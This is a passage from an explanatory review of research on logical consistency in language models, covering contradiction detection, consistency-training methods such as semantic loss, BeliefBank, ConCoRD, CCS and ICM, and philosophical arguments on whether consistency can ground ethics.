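3. **Invariance.** The model sees the same puzzle in two logically equivalent wordings. Let p and q be its probabilities for the next word under each wording. Training adds a penalty of ½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], averaged over the words of the correct answer. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the penalty is zero when the wording makes no difference.
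4. **Reward.** The model writes its own answers. A forward-chaining program works out the correct one and gives +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

These are the results for Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| After stage | Basic puzzle | Necessary rule removed | Contradiction added | Rules reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
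| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |

In the third stage, the penalty taught the model to give the same answer when the rules were reworded, but it also made the model less responsive to changes that should alter the answer. The reward in the fourth stage corrected this, because the program's answer stays the same for a rewording and changes for a contradiction. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost some of its earlier gain on reworded rules, while an eight-billion-parameter model finished with 1.000 in all four columns.

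The rise from 0.00 to 1.00 on contradictory puzzles reflects learning the expected answer as well as any gain in logical ability. The examples and rewards taught the model that a contradiction makes every answer "false", which the untrained models may have had no way to know. The test puzzles were new but came from the same template as the training puzzles.

Bao and colleagues argue that the habit of checking premises matters more than practice on varied puzzles. Part of their evidence is a model trained on the varied puzzles without the checking step. They report its score on contradictions as 0.972 in the main comparison but 0.000 in an appendix. Its other scores are the same in both places, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and the comparison is weak evidence for their claim.

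They also tested a smaller model outside the template, on two existing collections of sentences. After all four stages, it recognized 98.2% of the contradictions in LogicNLI and 89.4% of those in MNLI, compared with 58.5% and 34.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both tests contained only contradictions, so a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%. These results therefore don't show that the model could tell contradictory sentences from compatible ones.

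### Long chains and one conflicting fact

Models that can give a third answer, "indeterminate", don't have to call a derivable statement false. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) offered this answer to sixteen open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 27 billion parameters. The problems consist of rules about meaningless symbols, such as "if X0 then X1", followed by a starting fact and a question about the last symbol.

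With a chain of 128 rules, 14 of the 16 models scored 95% or more, and most models also handled dozens of irrelevant rules. The researchers then used a chain of only five rules and added a premise that X2 is false, even though the starting fact and the first two rules entail that it is true. The only answer counted as correct was "indeterminate". The seven instruction-tuned models, which answer more or less directly, gave that answer once in 840 attempts. The nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of cases, depending on the model. Four of the smaller reasoning models did better when the conflicting premise came last, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first.

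The near-perfect scores on long chains are weaker evidence than they look. The correct answer was "true" for every long-chain problem and every test with irrelevant rules. A model that always wrote "true" would score 100% on both and 0% on contradictions, and the instruction-tuned models came very close to this pattern. The open models Vompa and Tammet tested did no better than chance on some much shorter derivations when they had to answer immediately, which makes it plausible that the instruction-tuned models were defaulting to "true".

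Islam and colleagues doubt that the low scores measure contradiction detection alone. The prompt asked for one of the three words but did not tell the models to use "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. "True" is also a defensible answer. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, and a paraconsistent reasoner that keeps passing support along the rules would also reach "true", since nothing negates the last symbol. So a model could detect the conflict and still answer "true".

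### Permission to report a contradiction

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, removed this ambiguity. They described an imaginary map through statements such as "Object 1 is five units east and two units north of Object 0", and asked where one object was relative to another. In one version the statements contradicted each other, and they prompted the model to answer "INCONSISTENT" if it detected this.

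There were as many statements as objects, so some of the statements had to form a loop. A loop is contradictory if following its steps doesn't lead back to the starting point. For example, B can't be five units east of A and C three units east of B if A is only four units west of C. To find such a conflict, the model has to add up the steps, which it also has to do to answer questions about a consistent map. The table compares the two abilities:

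| Model | Directions wrong on a consistent map | Contradictions reported |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0–3% | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 6% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26–27% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 72–73% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76–77% | 9.5% |

The models that could work out positions also found most of the contradictions. GPT-4o was clearly allowed to report them but did so in only 15% of 380 cases. Its error rate on consistent maps may exaggerate its difficulty with the arithmetic, since guessing between east and west would be wrong only half the time. In case studies, Lin and colleagues saw models work out the direction from B to A when asked for the direction from A to B, and then fail to reverse it.

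Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the models in this test wrongly answered "INCONSISTENT" about consistent maps. Frequent false alarms seem unlikely for o4-mini, because it handled consistent maps well when the prompt didn't offer that answer.

Detecting a contradiction in the prompt doesn't prevent a model from producing contradictions of its own. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues took sets of 20 people or works of art and asked about each pair separately, to find out which came first. They drew an arrow for each answer. If the answers are consistent, all 20 items fit into one order and every arrow points forwards. An answer that A came before B, B before C and C before A makes a loop. The inconsistency score for N items is

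arrows that point backwards / (N(N − 1)/2)

after a program has put the items in an order that fits most of the answers. For a set of mostly medieval figures, the score was 14.7% for o4-mini, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1. So o4-mini was no more consistent than GPT-4o here, though it was far better at spotting contradictions in a prompt. It saw only one pair at a time and never had the conflicting answers in front of it together.

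Llama-3-8B became only slightly more consistent after it learned more facts. Fine-tuning on dates and places raised the share of works of art it could date from 15% to 80%, but lowered its inconsistency score for works of art by only 1.2 points.

### Missing ability or unclear instructions

Both explanations have some support, but which one fits better depends on the model. Lack of ability better explains GPT-4o's results on the maps, since the instructions were explicit and it made many errors even when there was no contradiction. The same goes for Llama-3-8B. The o4-mini model had the ability and used it when given a clear instruction.

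The scores of zero are harder to interpret. The small models in Bao and colleagues' study and the instruction-tuned models in Islam and colleagues' may have failed to detect the contradiction, or detected it without linking it to the required answer. Some may have been biased toward the word "true". Unclear instructions alone could explain these scores, so the scores shouldn't count as evidence that the models couldn't detect a contradiction.

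How reasoning models handle contradictions also depends on more than the instructions. Two of the studies tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama. It answered "indeterminate" in 72.5% of Islam and colleagues' short problems without being told when to use the word. On Lin and colleagues' maps, it reported only 31% of the contradictions, although the prompt explained that option. For this model, the difficulty of deriving the contradiction evidently mattered more than the clarity of the request.

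A better experiment would use the same puzzles with and without a contradiction, and with and without an explanation of how to report one. None of the three studies did this. They also didn't test any leading model from 2026, so the poor results for GPT-4o may not apply to current systems.

### Explaining a contradiction away

In ordinary life, people often respond to a contradiction by looking for an explanation that would allow both statements to be true. In an example from Chan and colleagues, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, which makes sense if she buys it for her coworkers. Harman's view of reasoning as the revision of beliefs allows for this response, since adding a belief can be as sensible as giving one up.

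Chan and colleagues asked 13 models to write such explanations for 195 pairs of contradictory sentences. Here, two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true, which is a looser standard than in logic. In the source dataset, 100 people had judged each pair, and on average only 62% of them had called it a contradiction. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged the explanations. An explanation succeeded if it was compatible with the first sentence and the two together made the second sentence very likely.

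| Model | Success without written reasoning | Success with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.3% | 16.4% |

Most explanations were compatible with the first sentence. Models failed more often because the explanation didn't give enough support to the second. The percentages are rough, because when two human readers agreed about an explanation, the judge agreed with them only 82.3% of the time.

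Chan and colleagues also found that an explanation was less likely to succeed the longer the model had reasoned. Among answers with written reasoning, each doubling of the reasoning's length was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and for how many people had called the pair a contradiction. They see this as a sign of overthinking, but all 13 models did at least slightly better with written reasoning than without it. It is more likely that models write more about pairs that are harder for them, and that the human votes don't fully capture this difficulty.

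An explanation that resolves a contradiction can still be false. In the alarm puzzle, a model might suggest that the guard was wearing earplugs. That would reconcile the siren with the log only if rule 2 allows exceptions, and someone would still have to check whether the guard had earplugs.

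## Whether consistency can be trained without supplying the rules

Bao and colleagues trained models to halt at a contradiction, but they needed a forward-chaining program to solve every puzzle. No such program can check the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. Researchers have therefore tried to make a model's answers agree with each other while supplying less logic from outside. Some write a law of logic into the training objective, and others have a separate program repair the answers afterward. The most ambitious methods use no correct answers and rely only on agreement among the model's own.

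### A law of logic as a penalty

To turn "if A, then B" into a penalty, someone has to decide how far the rule holds when the model is only partly sure of A and B. Let a and b be the probabilities it gives them. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, give the rule the truth value min(1, b/a), which is 1 whenever b is at least as large as a. The loss is the negative logarithm of that value:

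−log min(1, b/a) = max(0, log a − log b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the loss is log 1.5, or about 0.41. It falls to zero if b rises to 0.9, a falls to 0.6, or the two meet in between. The loss doesn't depend on whether A and B are actually true, so it can be used on unlabelled examples.

Li and colleagues applied such penalties to a version of BERT that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One rule was that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. Four others linked three sentences. For example, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. A BERT model that scored about 90% on a standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied.

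| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the two-way rule | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| The same, among pairs where the rule applies | 59.7% | 25.5% |
| Triples that break a three-sentence rule | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| The same, among triples where a rule applies | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy on the standard test | 90.3% | 90.2% |

Part of this improvement came from the model making fewer claims. In one run, the contradictions it reported among 100,000 pairs fell from 18,679 to 4,685, while "neutral" answers rose from about 60,000 to 84,000. Many of the new "neutral" answers may be right, because the researchers had paired picture captions at random within a topic. But for the rule about P, H and Z, the violation rate among all triples fell from 1.8% to 0.2% because the model now seldom made the two judgements that trigger the rule. Among triples where the rule applied, the rate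 fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%.

A model that always answers "neutral" never breaks these rules, and Li and colleagues found that the penalties can push every answer to "neutral" when there are no labelled examples.

### A penalty that ignores wording

Li and colleagues' penalty also depends on the wording of the rule. If the model gives "not B" a probability of 0.4 and "not A" a probability of 0.1, the penalty for the contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39, which is more than three times the penalty for "if A, then B".

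*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the semantic loss, which avoids this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule, treating the statements as independent. Only "A true, B false" breaks the rule, and its probability here is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The other combinations add up to 0.64, so the loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.45, for both wordings.

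Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tuned language models with the semantic loss and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs. The rules and facts concerned everyday things, such as "if an albatross is a bird, then it can fly". They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six measures, three for agreement with known facts and three for agreement among its own answers. Training on negation and implication together raised Llama 2 7B's average across the six measures from 0.41 to 0.80. Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger but did not have this training, averaged 0.55. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels lowered the smaller model's average to 0.35.

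Along with this gain, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 52.3 to 62.2, though Calanzone and colleagues judge that fluency did not suffer.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a broader test on 18 tasks, in which adding the semantic loss hardly changed average accuracy, even with correct formulas. Sudoku was an exception, with gains of 0.11 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the semantic loss, the network's consistency score was only 0.11 on sudoku but already above 0.98 on the simpler tasks, so the loss had little to correct there.

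### Removing circles from preferences

People can also put a law of logic into the training data. Language models often judge which of two texts is better, and these judgements can go round in a circle, as models' answers about dates did in the previous section. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, designed a method called REPAIR that removes such circles from human comparisons before a model learns from them. Each item gets the score

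(wins − losses) / comparisons

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D, and D to C. Then A scores 1/3, B and D score 0, and C scores −1/3. REPAIR ranks the items by score and writes out the comparisons that follow from the ranking. In this example it reverses only the preference for C over A.

Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on Llama 3 8B with comparisons of summaries, after flipping a tenth of the human judgements to simulate mistakes. Before training, the model's judgements contained no circular preferences in 81.1% of groups of five summaries. Training on the flawed comparisons raised this to 91.9%, and training on the repaired ones raised it to 95.4%. Training without the repair therefore achieved about three quarters of the gain. REPAIR also doubled the number of comparisons, so some of its advantage may come from the extra examples. The model agreed with people about 70%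 of the time after either kind of training.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers in a memory and let a solver change them, without retraining the model. They gathered 2,612 constraints from public databases, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Each constraint has a weight, and each answer is weighted by the model's confidence in it. The solver looks for the set of answers that minimizes the total weight of broken constraints and changed answers.

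The test used about 12,500 statements on 85 animals and plants. The solver raised the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised accuracy, measured by F1, from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a "yes". For instance, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree".

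The solver could also make a right answer wrong. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Enough weak constraints linked such answers to being a cat that the solver changed the first answer to "a rat is a cat".

Kassner and colleagues also tried reminding the model of three of its earlier answers before each question. Randomly chosen answers about the same animal or plant improved accuracy but not consistency. Consistency improved only when the system used the constraints to choose answers that might clash with the new one, which raised it to 81.0%. The system therefore needed information about which answers bore on each other, as well as the answers themselves.

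Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, obtained that information from a second network. Their system, ConCoRD, uses a network trained to recognize entailment and contradiction between sentences, much like the one Li and colleagues studied. It then scores each possible set of answers by multiplying two kinds of factor:

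- **Answers:** p/(1 − p) for each statement marked true, where p is the first model's probability for it. A statement marked false contributes 1.
- **Relations:** 1 − q for each broken relation, where q is the second network's confidence in that relation. A relation that holds contributes 1.

Suppose a model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9, "a sparrow has feet" 0.4 and "a sparrow is a fish" 0.6. The second network is 90% confident that the statement about birds entails the one about feet, and 95% confident that it contradicts the one about fish. These are four of the eight possible sets:

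| Bird | Feet | Fish | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Yes | No | No | 9 × 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 9 × 0.67 | 6.0 |

The top row contains the model's original answers, and the bottom row has the highest score of all eight. ConCoRD would change two answers because the model is much surer about "bird" than about the others. If the model had given "bird" only 0.6, the bottom row would score 1.0, and the winning set would make the sparrow a fish without feet. Both sets are consistent, and only the model's confidence decides between them. (A further setting in ConCoRD balances the answers against the relations, and this example weights them equally.)

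On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the Macaw model's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. When Mitchell and colleagues used the hand-gathered constraints instead, consistency was higher, at 0.934, but F1 was only 0.862.

Calanzone and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and the semantic loss, and reached an F1 of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.99. The comparison with ConCoRD is uneven, because the semantic loss trains the model on labelled facts that ConCoRD uses only to choose its settings. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning depended on labels being scarce. After ordinary fine-tuning on three quarters of the labelled facts, Macaw reached an F1 of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.98.

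### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only the relation between a statement and its denial. It turns a question, such as whether Lisbon is in Norway, into two texts. One, x⁺, ends with "yes", and the other, x⁻, ends with "no". A language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for "no", so that the last word alone doesn't give the texts away. Then they train a probe to turn each text's activations into a probability p that the text is true. The loss is

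[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is the penalty from the first section for probabilities that don't add up to one. The second term penalizes the probe for giving both texts probabilities near 0.5. If the probe gives both texts 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Training the probe uses no correct answers, but a probe that labels every true text false and every false text true has the same loss, so someone still has to decide which output means "true". Burns and colleagues reported that the probes were about four percentage points more accurate, on average, than the models' direct answers. The method didn't change the models' weights, so it extracts a consistent set of answers from a network but doesn't make the network more consistent.

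Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy the loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then the loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

This probe has zero loss, yet its output does not depend on whether Lisbon is in Norway. All 2ⁿ ways of answering n yes-or-no questions have zero loss. A probe can find only features that the network's activations represent in a suitable form, but the loss does not favour truth over the other features.

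Farquhar and colleagues also showed this in experiments. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each film review, and the probes learned to detect which word was added instead of whether the review was favourable. This objection seems to refute the idea that consistency under negation picks out truth. When the method succeeds, it is because truth happens to be prominent in the network's activations.

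### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) asks for more than agreement between a statement and its denial. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to let a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, label its own training examples. The search tries to maximize

U = α · P − I

P is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each label, given all the other examples and their labels. It is high when the labels fit a single concept, according to the model. I is the number of logical inconsistencies, and α sets the relative weight of P and I.

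The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any inconsistency this causes. It keeps the new label if U rises. It may also keep the label if U falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck on an early mistake.

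Wen and colleagues supply simple logical rules by hand. For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. For preferences, it is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The rules are meant to exclude trivial solutions, such as giving everything the same label, which makes every label easy to predict.

The rule about answers excludes only half of these trivial solutions. Suppose there are two problems with two competing answers each, and α is 1. The probabilities here are made up:

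| Labels | Probability of each label | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "true" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| One "true" and one "false" per problem | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| All "false" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |

I is 4 in the top row because the formula counts each clash in both directions. Calling every answer false breaks no rule and gets the best score here. A model that can recognize correct arithmetic might assign a low probability to the label "false" for it, which would lower the bottom row's score. ICM's good results suggest that something like this happens, in which case the model's knowledge counts against an all-false labeling that the logical rule allows.

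Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and factual claims. They beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the experiment again. One of them also replicated the experiment with different code.

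They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM in place of human preference labels. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The judge was another of Anthropic's models, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons with known answers.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. When five human annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct on the test examples. ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as training on correct labels.

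Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They decided that a poem mentioning the sun was always better than one that didn't, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The sun rule gives a perfectly consistent set of labels, but nothing led the model to use it rather than another idea of a good poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both the successes and this failure. It treats the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability according to the pretrained model, and proves that maximizing it works when that model already approximates the process that generates the data well. On this account, ICM brings out concepts the model learned from text and can't supply a standard that the text didn't contain.

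### How much of the logic people still supply

All of these methods use some handwritten logic. BeliefBank and ConCoRD clearly depend on hard-coded rules, which a solver applies whenever they repair a set of answers. In ConCoRD, a network learned which sentences entail which, but people wrote the procedure that uses its predictions.

The penalties used by Li and colleagues and by Calanzone and colleagues are the borderline case described in the first section. REPAIR supplies its rule less directly, because the model is given only comparisons. Contrast-Consistent Search also belongs with the penalties, although its only rule is the one for negation.

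ICM comes closest to learning without supplied rules. Its handwritten constraint can be stated in one sentence, and most of its success seems to depend on what the model learned from human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the search as unsupervised, but the whole process, including the original training, as semi-supervised. Wen and colleagues mainly measured whether the labels and the trained models were accurate. Their experiments are good evidence that agreement can help a model use what it knows, but weak evidence that the trained model contradicts itself less often.

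### Relations left out of training

A network that had learned consistency in general would also be consistent on logical relations it had never trained on. The evidence that consistency carries over is stronger for new subjects than for new relations. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower kinds. The share of implications its answers satisfied rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and its consistency under negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42, but its consistency on contrapositives fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

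When they trained separate copies on one relation at a time, the results were much more uneven:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Negation | Implication | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Negation only | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication only | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both together | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on implication respected nearly every implication, yet it gave the same answer to a statement and its denial 99% of the time, probably because its training contained no negated statements and it could ignore the word "not" without penalty. A model that agrees both that an albatross is an organism and that it isn't has not learned to be consistent in general. Calanzone and colleagues describe most of the effects between relations as positive, which is true if one also counts accuracy on facts.

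REPAIR had a similar gap. When a question was negated, a model trained on the repaired comparisons correctly reversed its preference only 60.8% of the time, slightly less than the 63.8% before training. The rate rose to 87.9% when Liu and colleagues added negated comparisons to the training data.

Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Penalising a model only for breaking the two-way rule also cut its violations of the three-sentence rules, from 15.2% to 6.3% of the cases where those rules applied. However, some of the training pairs came from the same collection of captions as the test data, and the shift towards "neutral" may explain part of the drop.

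The safest method so far is to train on every relation that matters, which requires somebody to list them. Calanzone and colleagues recommend this method when a developer is unsure which relations the model will need.

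## Whether consistency can be a basis for ethics

Someone training a model on every relation that matters in logic can find a list of them in a textbook. Ethics has no agreed list, but some philosophers have argued that consistency can supply one, because anyone who reasons consistently has to accept certain moral conclusions.

People who base ethics on consistency usually mean moral consistency, which is giving the same moral judgement to cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. This demands more than logical consistency. Suppose someone says that Ann may break her promise to Bob but Bob may not break his promise to Ann. The two claims do not contradict each other unless the speaker also accepts that there is no morally relevant difference between the promises.

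Consistency might be sufficient for ethics, so that a perfectly consistent agent would also be a good one. It might only be necessary, so that nobody could have correct moral views without it. Or it might be neither, but still useful for finding mistakes.

### Kant's universal law test

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could also will to become universal laws. A maxim is the policy behind an act. One of his examples is a person who borrows money on a false promise:

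1. The maxim is: "When I need money, I will promise to repay it, although I know I can't."
2. Imagine a world where everyone in need does this.
3. In that world nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making them.

The policy works only if most people don't follow it, so Kant concluded that it is wrong. He also rejected policies that everyone could follow but no rational agent could want everyone to follow. One such policy is to never help anyone, since everyone needs help at some point.

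The result of Kant's universalizability test depends on how someone words the maxim. A dishonest borrower could limit his maxim to people with his name and birthday, and promises would remain credible even if all of those people lied. Kantians reply that the maxim has to be the one he really acts on. But some sincere and harmless maxims also fail, such as going to the beach at six because nobody else is there. To get the right results, one must already know which features of an act matter.

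Programmers have tried to formalize the test. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes an abstract proposal that Tom Powers made but never implemented, and a later version that other researchers wrote in a logic programming language.

### Hare on the meaning of "ought"

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argued that the demand for consistency comes from the meaning of "ought". Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it. A sincere speaker must also be willing for people to act on the judgement.

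In Hare's main example, with names added, Ann owes Bob money, Bob owes Cal money, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If Bob says he ought to send Ann to prison, he must also say Cal ought to send him there, provided the two debts are alike. Bob presumably doesn't want that, so he can't sincerely say he ought to send Ann to prison. The argument works even if Cal doesn't exist, because Bob also has to judge the imaginary case in which he is the debtor.

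Bob can avoid this conclusion by dropping the word "ought" and saying only that he wants Ann in prison, or he can accept the consequence. Hare discussed a Nazi who thinks that Jews should die and would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare called such people fanatics and thought that few existed, but he conceded that this kind of argument can't refute them.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

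In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to stop people from escaping morality by avoiding moral words. He started from claims that, in his view, everyone makes simply by acting. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
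5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Step 6 applies moral consistency, which requires the same reason to support the same right. Critics mostly dispute step 4. Gewirth defended it by arguing that if I denied having the right, I would have to accept that other people may take my freedom away, which would contradict step 3.

But the "must" in step 3 expresses a need, whereas "may" expresses permission. A chess player might need to keep her queen to win, but her opponent is still allowed to take it. Bernard Williams added in 1985 that someone who claims no right has not given others permission, because he might have no rules for other people at all. An agent can therefore stop at step 3 without contradiction. This objection seems decisive, because step 4 first introduces other people's duties.

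### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is less ambitious, because it starts from moral beliefs that people already hold. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. She can add an exception to the principle or give up the judgement about the murderer. She keeps revising her principles and judgements in this way until the principles fit the judgements and help explain them.

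BeliefBank's solver did something similar when it changed a model's least confident answers to fit the others, and it sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People run the same risk. A racist who is surer of his prejudice than of his occasional doubts could reach equilibrium by dropping the doubts. Defenders of the method reply that people should also test their views against science and rival moral theories. This gives them more chances to find a mistake but doesn't guarantee they will.

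### Consistent agents with terrible aims

David Hume gave a general reason to doubt that consistency is enough for ethics. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Unlike a belief, a desire doesn't represent anything as true, so reason can't show it to be mistaken.

A modern version is the ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary emperor whose only ultimate aim is to make other people suffer. He makes no mistakes of fact or logic. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) defines a set of attitudes as coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at the same time. Caligula is coherent by this definition, since all his beliefs could be true while he achieves all his aims.

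Sharon Street discussed Caligula in a 2009 paper, together with a character invented by Derek Parfit, a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man might schedule an agonizing operation for a Tuesday to avoid slight pain on another day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one reading of the case, in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation, so his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. Caligula doesn't have this problem, because he wants the same thing every day.

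Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, because she thinks a person's reasons depend on their own values. Parfit held that everyone has reasons not to cause suffering, whatever they value. If Parfit is right, Caligula's aim is wrong but still consistent. Both views therefore imply that consistency is not enough for ethics.

Logic also doesn't determine which similarities are morally relevant. An employer who rejects every applicant over 50 treats like cases alike if age is the relevant similarity. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues noticed this problem when listing the qualities a moral machine should have in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*. A machine could learn a long list of principles that are consistent and apply to everyone but are also arbitrary and too restrictive, so they asked for as few firm principles as possible. That doesn't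 solve the problem, because someone with only one principle, like Caligula, can still be consistent and immoral.

### When duties conflict

Even if consistency isn't sufficient for ethics, it might still be necessary. Moral dilemmas are the main challenge to this idea. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether someone should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind, a case where one duty clearly outweighs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* also describes Sophie, a prisoner in a concentration camp. A guard tells her to choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. She has the same reason to save each child, so neither duty takes priority.

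Williams's *Ethical consistency* (1965) compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. In one of his examples, a goddess is delaying the Greek commander Agamemnon's fleet on its way to Troy, and he must kill his daughter to satisfy her. As a commander he ought to do it, but as a father he ought not to. Beirlaen explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011) that Williams thought this conflict came from the facts, not from logic. If the goddess weren't delaying the fleet, Agamemnon could fulfil both duties. By contrast, a man who thinks he ought to hunt foxes and ought to avoid all blood sports couldn't do both in any conceivable world.

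In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defined a set of moral rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in every situation that arises there. In one of Beirlaen's examples, Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7pm and another at a distant gym at the same time. She can't keep both promises, but the rule "keep your promises" is still consistent, because people could live in a world where promises never clash. Barcan Marcus inferred that we should arrange our lives to avoid such conflicts.

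Her definition makes consistency a reasonable requirement for principles but not for a person's duties on a particular day. If an adviser tells Mary that she ought to be in both places, the advice may be unhelpful, but it isn't necessarily illogical. Beliefs are different, because the guard in the alarm puzzle can't have both woken and stayed asleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams thought that a rational person must see conflicts between beliefs as ultimately removable, but need not see ethical conflicts that way.

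### How two duties can make everything obligatory

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation. It writes O(A) for "it ought to be that A". The standard version includes these two rules:

- **Agglomeration:** from O(A) and O(B), infer O(A and B).
- **Inheritance:** if A entails B, then from O(A), infer O(B).

Applied to Agamemnon, they allow the following proof:

1. O(he kills her) and O(he does not kill her). (His two duties.)
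2. O(he kills her and does not kill her). (Agglomeration.)
3. "He kills her and does not kill her" entails "he burns his ships". (A contradiction entails everything.)
4. O(he burns his ships). (Inheritance.)

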